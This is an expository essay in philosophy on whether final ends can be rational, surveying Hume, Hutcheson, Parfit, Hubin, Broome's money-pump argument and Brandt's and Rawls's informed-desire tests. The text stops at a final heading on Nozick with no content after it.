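# Can an End Itself Be Rational? Justified Goals and Goals Grounded in Human Nature

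## What does it mean to ask whether an end is rational?

*Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines practical reason as the human capacity for settling, by reflection, what to do. Nearly all philosophers who study it agree that a woman who wants to catch the nine o'clock train, knows the timetable and sets out at ten has used it badly by her own standards. They disagree about ends, and Wallace and Kiesewetter ask whether the norms of practical reason give people any way to criticise their ends or apply only to means.

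The best-known denial that an end can itself be rational comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that no desire is in itself contrary to reason. Two different kinds of account oppose his view. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert hold that people act irrationally when they harm themselves without an adequate reason, meaning one strong enough to make the self-harm rational. Other philosophers start from human nature. Philippa Foot, for example, used the term "natural goodness" for the goodness a living thing has by living as its kind of life requires. Writers in this dispute use "end", "reason" and "rational" in several senses each, so their arguments are hard to follow until those senses are fixed.

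### From a means to a final end

Derek Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful. Hume thought the man could give no further reason for hating pain, and that it would be absurd to ask for one, since the questions cannot go on for ever. The man wants exercise as a means to health and health as a means to avoiding pain, but he wants to avoid pain for its own sake. Anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and not only as a means, is a *final end*. Other writers call it a "terminal goal" or "ultimate end".

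Hume concluded in the passage that something must be "desirable" on its own account, but Parfit replies that Hume should have written "desired" to be consistent with his own theory. Much of the dispute over rational ends is about whether the chain stops at a fact about the man's psychology, as "desired" implies, or at something about pain that gives him a reason to avoid it, as "desirable" implies.

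Different people's chains end in different places. Parfit imagines someone who wants medical treatment to restore his health, wants health to finish a great work of art, and wants to finish it to win posthumous fame. The chain stops there if he wants fame for itself, but has another link if he wants it only to confound his critics. Parfit rejects the old idea that all such chains end in pleasure, and describes a case in which pleasure is a means. A power-hungry businessman basking in the sun says he is doing it for enjoyment, but his doctor has warned him that unless he relaxes, his health will suffer and with it his pursuit of wealth and power. Whether something is a final end therefore depends on its place in a particular person's motives, and can't be determined from the thing alone.

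Philosophers often make the same point about desires. A *basic desire* is one that does not rest on another desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) says that the desire for a drink of water is normally basic, while the desire to turn on the tap rests on the desire for water and the belief that the tap will supply it. How a desire arose does not affect whether it is basic. Hubin imagines a woman who has associated taps with cool drinks for so long that she now wants to turn taps just for the sake of turning them. Her desire grew out of another one but no longer depends on it, so it is basic. Most people would find it odd, but whether it is irrational depends on what "irrational" means.

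### Instrumental, structural and substantive rationality

*Foundations of Rationality* (Chater, 2025) calls rationality one of the most central concepts in cognitive science and one of the least well defined. Philosophers have distinguished some of its senses, three of which matter here.

*Instrumental rationality* is choosing suitable means to whatever ends one has. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and then takes no means to that end. The failure would be the same if the decision had been foolish. Way reports a common suggestion that acting rationally requires nothing more than instrumental rationality. Anyone who accepts this must conclude that a final end can be neither rational nor irrational, because, taken as final, it is not a means to anything and so cannot be a good or bad one.

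*Structural rationality* is coherence among an agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a person who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. She might have decent grounds for each belief, but the three cannot all be true. Many instrumental failures are also failures of coherence. In another of their examples, someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, but does not intend to get on her bike.

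She can resolve the incoherence by forming the intention to ride, dropping the plan to shop, or ceasing to believe that she needs the bike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, any of the three will do if the requirement applies to the whole combination of attitudes, but some philosophers object to that reading because it treats the three options alike. On that reading, her incoherence shows that she must change her attitudes somehow, but not whether shopping was worth planning.

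*Substantive rationality* is responding correctly to the reasons there are, which may include reasons for or against an end. These are *normative reasons*, considerations that count for or against an action or end whether or not they move the agent. Parfit describes a choice between an hour of mild pain now and an hour of agony tomorrow. Suppose a woman picks the agony, knowing what both would be like. Her choice fits everything else she now wants and she pursues it efficiently, so she is instrumentally and structurally rational. But if the difference between mild pain and agony is a reason to prefer the mild pain, she has failed to respond to it, which is a failure of substantive rationality. Followers of Hume deny that the difference gives her any such reason unless it bears on something she wants, or would want after thinking the facts over.

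Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, call structural rationality "coherence" and substantive rationality "reasonableness", and argue that the distinction between them is deep. Confusing the two can make an argument fail, and Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, finds this confusion in a classic paper that Foot published in 1972. Foot held that a man acts irrationally when he defeats his own purposes. Since a villain need not do that, she concluded that moral requirements do not necessarily give everyone a reason to act. Worsnip answers that defeating one's own purposes is a structural failing, and that a person can ignore a reason without being incoherent. The villain's coherence is therefore no evidence about what reasons he has. Likewise, showing that a man's final end fits perfectly with the rest of his attitudes does not show that there is no reason against it.

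### What there is reason to want, and what it is rational to want

Parfit separates two questions that people often treat as one in ordinary speech. What a person has reason to want or do depends on the facts, while what it is rational for her to want or do depends on her beliefs. Suppose a hotel guest wrongly believes that the building is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. If the canal is frozen, he has a reason not to jump, but it cannot influence him because he hasn't noticed the ice. Or suppose a patient does not know that a dangerous treatment would save her life. She has most reason to take the treatment, but it would be irrational for her to take it. Worsnip makes a similar point about a diner who had no way of knowing that his fish contained salmonella. He was not irrational to eat it, even though the salmonella was a decisive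 reason not to.

Parfit says the two questions have the same answers when the agent knows the relevant facts. This is why his test cases involve people who know exactly what they are choosing. If they didn't know, their ignorance would excuse them, and we couldn't tell whether anything was wrong with the end.

If beliefs settle what is rational, a man could apparently make any end rational by believing it to be good. Parfit avoids this result by treating beliefs about reasons and value differently from beliefs about ordinary facts. If a man wants agony because he thinks it worth having in itself, his desire is rational only if that evaluative belief is rational, and Parfit thinks it is not. Thomas Scanlon, whose view Parfit discusses, would keep the word "irrational" for people who fail to respond to their own judgements about reasons. He would not call the man who sincerely approves of agony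 irrational, though the man would still be open to strong rational criticism. Parfit regards this as a difference of vocabulary and prefers to call irrational whatever is open to the strongest kinds of rational criticism. The difference can still mislead readers, since two writers can agree about everything wrong with an end and disagree about whether to call it irrational.

### Four criticisms of an end

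Someone who calls another person's end irrational may have any of these complaints in mind:

- the end rests on a false belief;
- it conflicts with the agent's other ends;
- having it has bad effects;
- its object is not worth pursuing.

Only the complaint about the object, meaning what the agent wants as she understands it, is a criticism of the end itself. We can test whether a complaint is of this kind by holding the object fixed and changing the facts, her other ends, or the side effects of her wanting it. If the complaint disappears, it was about whatever we changed.

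One complaint against a desire is that it rests on a false belief. Hubin's example is a desire to wear a garlic necklace, which rests on a belief in vampires. If vampires existed and garlic kept them off, the complaint would no longer apply, but the desire would be the same. The desire is also derivative. Once the wearer learns the truth, he loses interest in the necklace but still wants to be safe, so correcting the belief doesn't change his final end. Parfit doubts that the complaint works even against derivative desires. He imagines wanting to smoke because he believes it will protect his health, on the grounds that a neighbour smoked until the age of 100. The belief is irrational, but the desire is sensible given the belief. Wanting to smoke because of a well-supported belief that smoking damages health would be an irrational desire based on a rational belief.

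Having conflicting ends is often not irrational. In Parfit's example, a parent in a disaster can save either of two children but not both. If the parent knows this, it would be irrational to intend to save both, but not to keep wanting to. Even when a person should give up one of two conflicting ends, the conflict doesn't determine which one. A man who wants both to be a concert pianist and to spend his life at sea can remove the conflict by giving up either end, and the one he keeps is unchanged.

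The complaint about effects is the easiest to mistake for a complaint about the end. Hubin grants that a desire to watch the late show every night may be irrational if it interferes with things that matter more to the viewer. If the viewer finds a job that starts at noon, the conflict may disappear. Parfit distinguishes *object-given* reasons to want something, which come from facts about the thing wanted, from *state-given* reasons, which come from facts about wanting it. He says that if he knew he would be tortured tomorrow, it might be better for him to want the torture, because he would then look forward to it happily. That would give him a reason to make himself want it, if he could, but it would not make the torture worth wanting. Hubin mentions a case that runs the other way, John Stuart Mill's paradox of happiness, which suggests that people whose overriding desire is their own happiness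 would do better to cultivate other desires, though nobody concludes from this that happiness is not worth having.

The remaining possibility is that an end is irrational because of its object. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future suffering in the usual way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day of the week. He has no false belief to correct, since he knows that the agony will hurt just as much and be just as much his own, and he regards Tuesday as a mere convention of the calendar. We can also suppose that his preference frustrates nothing else he now wants. If anything is wrong with it, the fault lies in preferring the agony to the mild pain, and Parfit says that this preference is irrational. Parfit allows that people who choose the worse of two ordeals usually see something more in it, such as a deserved punishment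 or a way to strengthen the will, and that this may be enough to make their choice rational. But they want the ordeal for that further feature, and the man in his example does not.

On Hubin's *neo-Humean view*, a basic desire can be irrational because of its effects on the agent's other desires, but never because of its object, at least in any sense that would stop the desire from giving the agent reason to act on it. Parfit thinks some desires can be irrational because of their objects, but he exempts a large class, including thirst, hunger and people's likes and dislikes among their own present sensations. If one person enjoys a sensation that another hates, he says, neither has made a mistake.

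### Prohibited, allowed and required

Michael Smith observes in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?* that people who judge conduct commonly sort it into what an agent must do, may do and must not do. The same categories apply to ends. An end is *rationally required* if it is irrational not to pursue it, *rationally prohibited* if it is irrational to pursue it, and *rationally allowed* if it is neither required nor prohibited.

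The claim that some ends are prohibited does not imply that some ends are required. If the only possible ends were learning Icelandic, counting blades of grass, and suffering agony for its own sake, the third could be irrational, and so prohibited, while the other two were allowed. An agent could then adopt either of the allowed ends, both, or neither without being irrational. This case involves no contradiction, yet one end is prohibited and none is required.

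A prohibition on seeking agony is weaker than a requirement to avoid it. A person who has never thought about agony satisfies the prohibition without having adopted any end. The same distinction applies when someone compares two ordeals. If it is irrational to prefer the more painful one, she can still prefer the milder one or be indifferent between them. To show that she must prefer the milder one, we have to add that indifference is irrational too. Parfit would add this, since he thinks that the greater pain gives her a reason to prefer the other ordeal, but it is an extra premise that needs its own defence.

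Good reasons for an end do not automatically make it required either. As Parfit points out, believing that one aim is worth achieving does not imply that others are not. Bernard Gert takes irrationality as the basic concept and counts any action that is not irrational as rational, according to McMaster University's lecture notes, *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Common Morality* explains that this leaves room for choice, because some reasons can make an otherwise irrational act rational even though it is not irrational to ignore them. For instance, the benefit to a stranger might make it rational to give away a kidney without making it irrational to keep both. Joshua Gert (2004), in *Brute rationality*, likewise separates the role of reasons in justifying an action from their role in requiring it. He concludes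 that everything morality requires is rationally permissible, but so is much selfish and immoral action.

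## Why do many philosophers hold that no end is irrational in itself?

Before Hume, his older contemporary and ally Francis Hutcheson denied that reason can judge final ends, arguing that reasons for ends must stop somewhere. Hume added an argument about what desires are. Donald Hubin, a recent defender of Hume's conclusion, thinks Hume's argument for it fails, so the view now needs other support.

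### Hutcheson's regress

Hutcheson's argument appears in his *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense* (1728), where he discusses "exciting reasons", meaning truths that move a person to pursue something. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, quotes the passage. Hutcheson asks whether any exciting reasons, prior to all ends, move people to adopt one end rather than another. He answers no, on these grounds:

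1. An exciting reason for pursuing something is a truth showing that it will help to bring about a further end.
2. An ultimate end is something a person desires without a view to anything else.
3. If a person had an exciting reason for an ultimate end, he would want it for the sake of something further, and it would not be ultimate.
4. So either ultimate ends have no exciting reasons, or there are no ultimate ends and people desire each thing for another in an infinite series.

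Hutcheson thought it obvious that people have ultimate ends. He still gave reason a role, because he held that a person acts reasonably by forming true opinions about what his possible actions will lead to and then choosing the action that best serves his instincts.

The argument depends on the assumption that only a further end can supply a reason. Someone who thinks the way pain feels is itself a reason to avoid it will agree that the chain of ends stops at avoiding pain, but will hold that there is a reason for that end too. Culver and Gert, for instance, end the chain with a list of harms.

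Even if Hutcheson is right about exciting reasons, some ultimate ends could still be irrational. Exciting reasons are considerations that move people, and a normative reason may fail to move anyone. Having no reason for an end is also different from having a reason against it. A man with no reason to count blades of grass may have no reason not to. To show that ultimate ends are beyond criticism, Hutcheson would have to add that a reason against an end, like a reason for one, must point to a further end, which the first end frustrates. Anyone who rejected his assumption about reasons for ends would reject this too.

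Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, argues that Hutcheson's discussion of exciting reasons is not, despite first appearances, part of his attempt to show that moral ideas come from a sense. If so, the regress argument can succeed or fail independently of his theory of the moral sense.

### Hume on passion and truth

Philosophers and ordinary people, Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, observes, often talk of a combat between passion and reason, and hold that people are virtuous only so far as they follow reason. This is section 2.3.3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, and in it he argues that no such combat can take place. His "passions" include desires as well as emotions. The argument has three premises:

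1. Reason discovers truth and falsehood, so a thing is contrary to reason only if it conflicts with a truth.
2. Only something that represents the world as being a certain way can conflict with a truth.
3. A passion represents nothing. It is what Hume calls an "original existence".

It follows that no passion can be contrary to reason. For example, the desire to catch a bus at six cannot be false, even if the belief that a bus leaves at six is.

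Hume drew this conclusion in its most extreme form in a passage quoted in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018). He writes that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his own lesser good to his greater. He was not recommending any of these preferences. But his argument also implies that the opposite preferences do not conform to reason, since a passion can neither agree nor conflict with a truth.

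Some commentators have treated these lines as exaggeration meant to attract attention. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, argues that Hume meant what he wrote, and counts this against his theory. One of Piper's examples is the American tycoon Howard Hughes, who in his last years wanted to lie drugged in a dark, dirty room, cut off from all human contact, watching old films and accumulating land and money. Piper thinks such ends are plainly irrational and that Hume cannot explain why.

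Hume did allow that people may call a passion unreasonable in a derivative sense, when it rests on a mistaken judgement. The mistake may be about whether something exists, as when someone wants a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires, or about causes and effects. Hubin imagines a man who wants to keep away from a precipice because he thinks the edge is likely to turn to whipped cream. Even then, Hume says, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgement". Hubin points out that only a derivative desire can be unreasonable in this way.

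Parfit disputes the premise that only a conflict with truth can make something contrary to reason. "Besides reasons for believing," he writes, "there are reasons for acting." If so, a desire or an action might go against those reasons without being false.

Hubin thinks Hume has a reply, but an inadequate one. Hume could say that an action is irrational only when the agent's beliefs about its effects are irrational, so that practical rationality is just theoretical rationality applied to action. But a gambler might care only about his winnings and know that each coin toss is independent of the last, yet after five heads in a row take poor odds on tails, as if tails were due. His bet is irrational even though all his beliefs are rational. Actions can therefore be irrational although they represent nothing, so Hume's argument fails.

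### Hubin's repair

The gambler's fault, however, is that he serves his own end badly, which is no reason to criticise the end itself. Hubin can therefore give up Hume's argument and keep its conclusion. On Hubin's neo-Humean view, we can criticise the effects of a basic desire but not the desire itself.

Critics of Hume can ask how satisfying a desire could make an action rational if the desire is itself irrational. Hubin therefore asks whether a basic desire can be "rationally impotent", meaning that it does nothing to make the actions that satisfy it rational. Suppose a man wants, for no further reason, to touch every lamp post he passes, and the habit makes him late for work. He has a reason to get rid of the desire. If the desire were impotent, it would give him no reason to touch a lamp post, even on a free afternoon. But on Hubin's view, as long as he has the desire, it gives him some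 reason to touch the next lamp post, even if he has more reason to get to work.

Hubin leaves out desires that are logically impossible to satisfy. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a theorem and doesn't know that no proof exists. Going by her own beliefs, she has a reason to try. If we keep her desire but correct her beliefs, as an adviser would, nothing she can do is a means to a proof, so her desire gives her no reason to act. This has nothing to do with whether the proof was worth wanting. Hume's critics worry about people who would let the world end to save a finger from a scratch, and what those people want is logically possible.

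Hubin argues that every basic desire for something possible gives a person some reason to act. He rejects three proposed tests for irrational ends, from Richard Brandt, Richard Norman and Parfit, and argues that the neo-Humean view is plausible enough that its critics must produce a theory against it. He admits that the failure of these three tests does not prove that a fourth would fail. His case therefore depends heavily on the initial plausibility of the view, which is weakest in cases like that of the man who wants agony for its own sake. Hubin has to say that this man has some reason to seek it. He suggests in a note that "intrinsic valuing" might be a better term than "desire", because passing desires that reflect nothing a person values may give no reasons. This change would let him deny that a sudden urge to touch a hot stove gives a reason, but he would still have to say that someone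 who steadily values his own agony has some reason to seek it.

The position still has unusual standing in philosophy. *Slaves of the Passions*, by Mark Schroeder, defends a Humean account of reasons, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book describes that account as the one theory philosophers must argue against before moving on to their own.

### Two more radical positions

The economist Ludwig von Mises makes a stronger claim than Hubin. In *Human Action*, he holds that the words "rational" and "irrational" are "inappropriate and meaningless" when applied to ultimate ends. He also declines to call badly chosen means irrational. He says that doctors who had treated cancer a century earlier with methods since abandoned were badly instructed, but that they did their best and did not act irrationally. For Mises, all human action is rational, and the opposite of action is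 a bodily reflex, such as the body's defence against a poison.

Mises mainly argues that nobody can substitute his own value judgements for another person's, or is qualified to say what would make another person happier. This is a good reason to be cautious about criticising other people's ends, but it doesn't make the criticism meaningless. A critic who is badly placed to judge may just be wrong, and people can also criticise their own ends. Mises is partly setting out a method for economics, which he says studies means and takes ends as given. Economists could follow that method even if some ends were irrational.

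Finlay is radical about means. Followers of Hume usually say that everything a person ought to do depends on her desires, and that she ought to take the means to her ends. Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard, among others, have objected that these claims conflict. The requirement to take the means is supposed to hold whatever a person wants, so it cannot depend on any particular desire. Anyone who accepts this one requirement of pure reason has no principled ground for ruling out others, possibly including requirements about ends.

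Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, replies that Hume himself escapes the objection because he accepts no rational norms at all. Finlay knows of no place where Hume explicitly says that failing to pursue the means to one's ends is not contrary to reason. But he thinks this follows from Hume's claim that actions and volitions, like passions, can be neither contrary nor conformable to reason.

Finlay defends this position, which many philosophers find absurd. He argues that a genuine norm of reason must be one that people can break and can reasonably be expected to follow. "Take the necessary means to whatever you want" is not a reasonable norm, because a man who can get his wife a sapphire ring only by stealing one may give up the idea of the ring. Finlay does find a revised version reasonable: anyone who intends an end, and believes that some action is necessary for it, ought to intend the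 action or stop intending the end. But he thinks nobody can break this rule, because to intend an end is to intend to do what will bring it about. A person who does not intend what she believes necessary therefore does not intend the end. On Finlay's account, a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette has either dropped his resolution or deceived himself about it.

Other Humeans think that people can fail to serve their own ends. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* distinguishes a desire's standing strength from how strongly it moves someone at a given moment. A vivid experience, such as the smell of a friend's cigarette, can make a desire move someone more strongly than its standing strength warrants. A smoker may then act against what he wants most, which is irrational.

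A Humean can also accept an instrumental requirement without conceding much about ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Darwall treats it as a requirement of coherence that has no consequences for what reasons people have. On this view, the smoker's attitudes clash, but the clash doesn't show whether he has a reason to quit. A Humean who gives this reply must accept that attitudes can be irrational in combination.

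### A money pump

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, distinguishes extreme Humeans from moderate ones. Extreme Humeans hold that no preference is irrational, and place no constraints on sets of preferences. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational, but hold that some sets of preferences are. One common constraint is transitivity, which requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C not to prefer C to A.

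A money pump shows what can go wrong for someone who violates it. Maurice, a character of Broome's, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Suppose he has a mountaineering holiday booked and £100 in the bank, and will pay £10 for any change he prefers. A travel agent offers him Rome, then home, then the mountains again, and he pays £10 each time. He now has the holiday he started with and £70. Two more rounds would leave him with the same holiday and £10.

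We can find fault with this without criticising any of Maurice's ends, because he would rather go mountaineering with £100 than with £10, and his own preferences led him from the first to the second. The loss depends on his wanting money and on his taking each offer without thinking about the next. If he foresaw the whole series, he could refuse to trade. So the money pump illustrates a conflict among his preferences, but it does not prove that everyone with cyclic preferences will lose money.

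Transitivity also doesn't determine which preference Maurice should change. Reversing his preference between mountaineering and home gives the order home, then Rome, then mountaineering. Reversing the one between home and Rome gives Rome, then mountaineering, then home. Reversing the one between Rome and mountaineering gives mountaineering, then home, then Rome. All three orders are coherent, and each has a different holiday at the top. A man who ranked his finger above the world could also satisfy transitivity, provided that he ranked everything else consistently with that.

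### Maurice's defence

Broome uses Maurice to argue that a Humean is not entitled to even this modest requirement. Maurice may say that he has been misunderstood. In Mamou's telling, he does not want to look like a coward by turning down the mountains to stay at home, but he sees no such shame in staying at home instead of visiting Rome. He therefore distinguishes four outcomes where the travel agent sees three. From best to worst, he ranks them as home after refusing Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after refusing the mountains, so his preferences no longer form a cycle.

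He would still pay the £30, but for a different reason in the last payment. Being offered the mountains turns a comfortable stay at home into a cowardly one, and he pays to avoid it.

Redescriptions like this are sometimes clearly right. Mamou takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest chooses between two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. This is not irrational, because for a polite guest, taking the bigger of two apples is different from taking an apple instead of an orange.

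But anyone can do what Maurice does. Whenever a person's choices go in a circle, they can count one of the options as two different options, depending on what they turned down to get it, and the choices no longer go in a circle. If every such division is legitimate, transitivity rules out no pattern of choice.

Broome sees two ways to prevent this. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could count them as different but say that rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. If Maurice must be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, he cannot rank one first and the other last, so the original charge of irrationality applies again.

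Either solution implies that some preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers, which a Humean denies. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". His claim is about practical preferences, which are preferences between options a person could face in a choice. A preference between staying at home after refusing Rome and staying at home after refusing the mountains is not practical, because each option includes a different refusal, so Maurice can never choose between them.

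### What a Humean can reply

A Humean can answer that how finely to describe Maurice's options depends on what he himself cares about. James Dreier, whose reply Mamou discusses, would ask Maurice whether he cares that staying at home means turning down the mountains. One sign that he does would be that he ranks staying at home after turning down Rome above mountaineering, although he could never face that choice. His preferences are rational if he cares about the difference, and irrational if he doesn't or hadn't noticed the cycle.

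Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong result. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice, but does so because a trip to Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem reasonable, yet nothing in her story suggests that she would rather stay at home after refusing Rome than go mountaineering. Dreier could extend the test to every comparison of this kind, but people would then have to consider a great many impossible choices to count as rational.

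Mamou's own reply is that decision theory takes a description of the options as given and assumes that it includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. Maurice violates transitivity if the three-way description meets that assumption, but not if he needs the four-way description. He cannot claim that both are complete, so transitivity still rules out some preferences. Mamou grants that this reply would not stop someone from raising Broome's objection again over how to choose the description.

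If what an agent cares about determines how we describe the outcomes, transitivity rules out the cycle of preferences for a man who cares only about where he spends his holiday. But it cannot rule out the cycle for someone who also cares about a further difference, however pointless that difference seems. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't mind future agony if it falls on a Tuesday. This man treats agony on a Tuesday and agony on a Wednesday as different outcomes, and he can rank them consistently. A Humean can accept this result. Anyone who rejects it has to say that the day of the week doesn't justify the preference, which is a judgement about what is worth wanting.

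### Coherence among desires

Philosophers who study structural rationality have written much more about beliefs and intentions than about desires, perhaps because wanting two incompatible things is often reasonable. But other combinations of desires look incoherent. Suppose a gardener wants her tomatoes to survive and believes that only rain will save them, yet has no desire for rain. She can't make it rain, so she has not failed to intend anything. Her desires still seem incoherent, which suggests a requirement to want what one believes to be a means to one's ends.

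The requirement demands too much when stated so simply, since most ends have countless outlandish means. It is more plausible if it applies only when a person has noticed the connection between means and end. It also needs to start from final ends, which are wanted for their own sake. A man might want a country cottage as a means to rest and see that a second job would pay for it. He need not want the second job, because it would take away the rest he wanted the cottage for.

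According to a further proposal, a person is incoherent if he wants something for its own sake while believing that there is no reason to want it. Of the coherence requirements discussed here, this one comes closest to criticising a final end. It would apply to a miser who goes on hoarding money for its own sake after concluding that hoarding is pointless. But he could satisfy the requirement by convincing himself that hoarding is worthwhile, and a miser who had never doubted this would already satisfy it.

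## What tests have been proposed for finding irrational ends?

A miser who has never doubted that hoarding is worthwhile can satisfy every requirement of coherence, so anyone who thinks his end is irrational needs a test other than coherence. Some philosophers propose a procedure, such as exposure to the facts, and call an end irrational if it would not survive that procedure. Others examine the content of the end and ask whether anyone could sensibly want it for its own sake. Hubin rejects one test of the first kind, Richard Brandt's, and two of the second, Richard Norman's and Derek Parfit's.

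### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The American philosopher Richard Brandt set out his test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire, and to define "rationally desire" without using evaluative words. According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt observed that many kinds of psychotherapy change what patients want partly by confronting them with facts. He kept that element, removed the rest, and named the result "cognitive psychotherapy". It works like this:

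1. Pick out a desire that the person would still have if she put the likely consequences of satisfying it out of her mind.
2. Assemble the available information that is relevant to it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of lecture notes, explains "available" as whatever the science of her own time could in theory tell her. Information is relevant if its content would affect this desire and it would not have the same effect on every desire.
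3. She brings the information to mind repeatedly, at an appropriate time, in vivid detail and without doubting it.
4. Nothing else may influence her. The procedure excludes evaluative language, rewards, punishments, the prestige of a therapist and artificial relaxation.
5. If the desire would disappear, it is irrational. Otherwise it is rational.

The test depends on what the procedure would do, so nobody has to undergo it. Brandt adds that a person can lack a rational desire without being irrational, so passing the test makes an end rationally allowed but not required.

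Adrian Piper gives an example in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. Suppose a man learned as an infant to associate condensed milk with being cared for. As an adult he craves it so much that he neglects friendship and other sources of comfort. He may know that milk is not affection, but the association persists. If vividly and repeatedly recalling the difference would weaken the craving, Brandt would call the craving irrational. He would say the same of an adult who can't enjoy play because his parents used to punish him for it.

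The test is attractive because it can criticise a final end without claiming anything about what is worth wanting. But Hubin thinks it condemns many desires that have nothing wrong with them. A man who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he kept picturing where tripe comes from. A woman might stop wanting to spend her life with her partner if she knew every thought the partner has ever had. She will never know this, and Hubin cannot see why the imagined effect of knowing it should give her a reason to leave. If a desire disappears under the test because the person is squeamish or insecure, the fault may lie in those traits rather than in the desire.

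The same is true of desires that the procedure would create. The fact that vivid thoughts about tripe would give the man an aversion to it is not a reason for him to skip dinner tonight, when he has no such aversion. Brandt's restriction to relevant information does not help much either. Hubin points out that thinking about Nazi atrocities might spoil someone's appetite while strengthening her desire to oppose fascism. Under Brandt's definition, the atrocities are relevant to her dinner because thinking about them does not affect all her desires alike.

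Hubin concludes that the test of a desire is whether it *should* survive exposure to the facts, not whether it would. Brandt cannot adopt this test without a standard for judging how people respond to facts, and he designed his procedure to do without one.

Brandt's test also counts some desires as rational that look irrational. Brandt accepted that some desires, learned firmly in childhood, may resist any amount of information and so count as rational. Sennett's example is an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends through drinking. If his craving stays just as strong when he faces all this, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Sennett suggests a third category, "non-rational", for desires that the facts neither weaken nor strengthen. This would avoid calling the alcoholic's craving rational, but many ordinary final ends would fall into the same category, so the test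 could not be used to assess them.

Brandt also worried that his test could count too many desires as irrational. Nearly every learned liking, including a fondness for Christmas carols or for one's own mother, could conceivably weaken if a person kept reminding herself how she acquired it. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repetition would *actually* weaken it. Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that this is no distinction, since what would happen is still hypothetical. Her objection seems too quick, because there can be a fact about what would happen to a particular woman's liking for carols, even if other outcomes are conceivable. The problem with Brandt's test is that two women might like carols equally and for the same reasons, yet one woman's liking would be irrational only because it was easier to weaken.

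Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, objects to an earlier version of Brandt's definition because it relies on what would happen to a desire under hypothetical conditions. He argues that we should look instead at what influences the desire in the person's actual situation. He tries to build a definition on that basis, but finds so many problems with it that he concludes nobody can yet define a rational desire informatively.

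Another repair to the test, described in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, is Peter Railton's proposal that what is good for someone is what a much better informed and more intelligent version of her would want for her. But Don Loeb objects that the wishes of such a superior being are no longer hers, and the approach originally appealed because it built a person's good out of her own desires. Another difficulty is that the better informed version could also be more squeamish.

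Even when Brandt's test gives a plausible result, it is unclear why the person should care. Brandt answered that people prefer to have rational desires and that irrational ones tend to leave them worse off. He admitted that this argument fails for anyone uninterested in happiness or in avoiding inner conflict. Hubin can accept all of this, because both reasons depend on what a person already wants. Neither shows that a desire that fails the test is "rationally impotent", meaning that it cannot make the actions that satisfy it rational.

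### The man who counts blades of grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls based his account of a person's good on a similar procedure. He held that a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose if he knew all the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and supports himself by solving mathematical problems for a fee.

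Rawls would first look for another explanation of why such a man counts grass. Perhaps he learned early in life to fear other people, and counts grass to avoid them. In that case he does not want to count grass for its own sake, and a good therapist might help him. But if he enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and no feasible treatment would change this, Rawls accepts that a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass. More information would not change his mind.

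In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper uses both Howard Hughes and the grass counter to object that a Humean can call such ends pathological but not irrational. However, the grass counter is a weak example of an irrational end because he enjoys counting. A philosopher who bases reasons on value can say that this pleasure gives him a reason to do it. Although Parfit holds that desires themselves never provide reasons, he agrees that the pleasure of fulfilling one can.

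Rawls's procedure gives a much more troubling result if the man instead wants agony for its own sake and knows from experience exactly what it is like. The procedure only supplies facts and time to think, and he already has both, so it need not change his mind. Anyone who thinks he has made a mistake must say either what he has overlooked or that he has seen all the facts and responded to them wrongly.

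### Nozick's conditions on preferences

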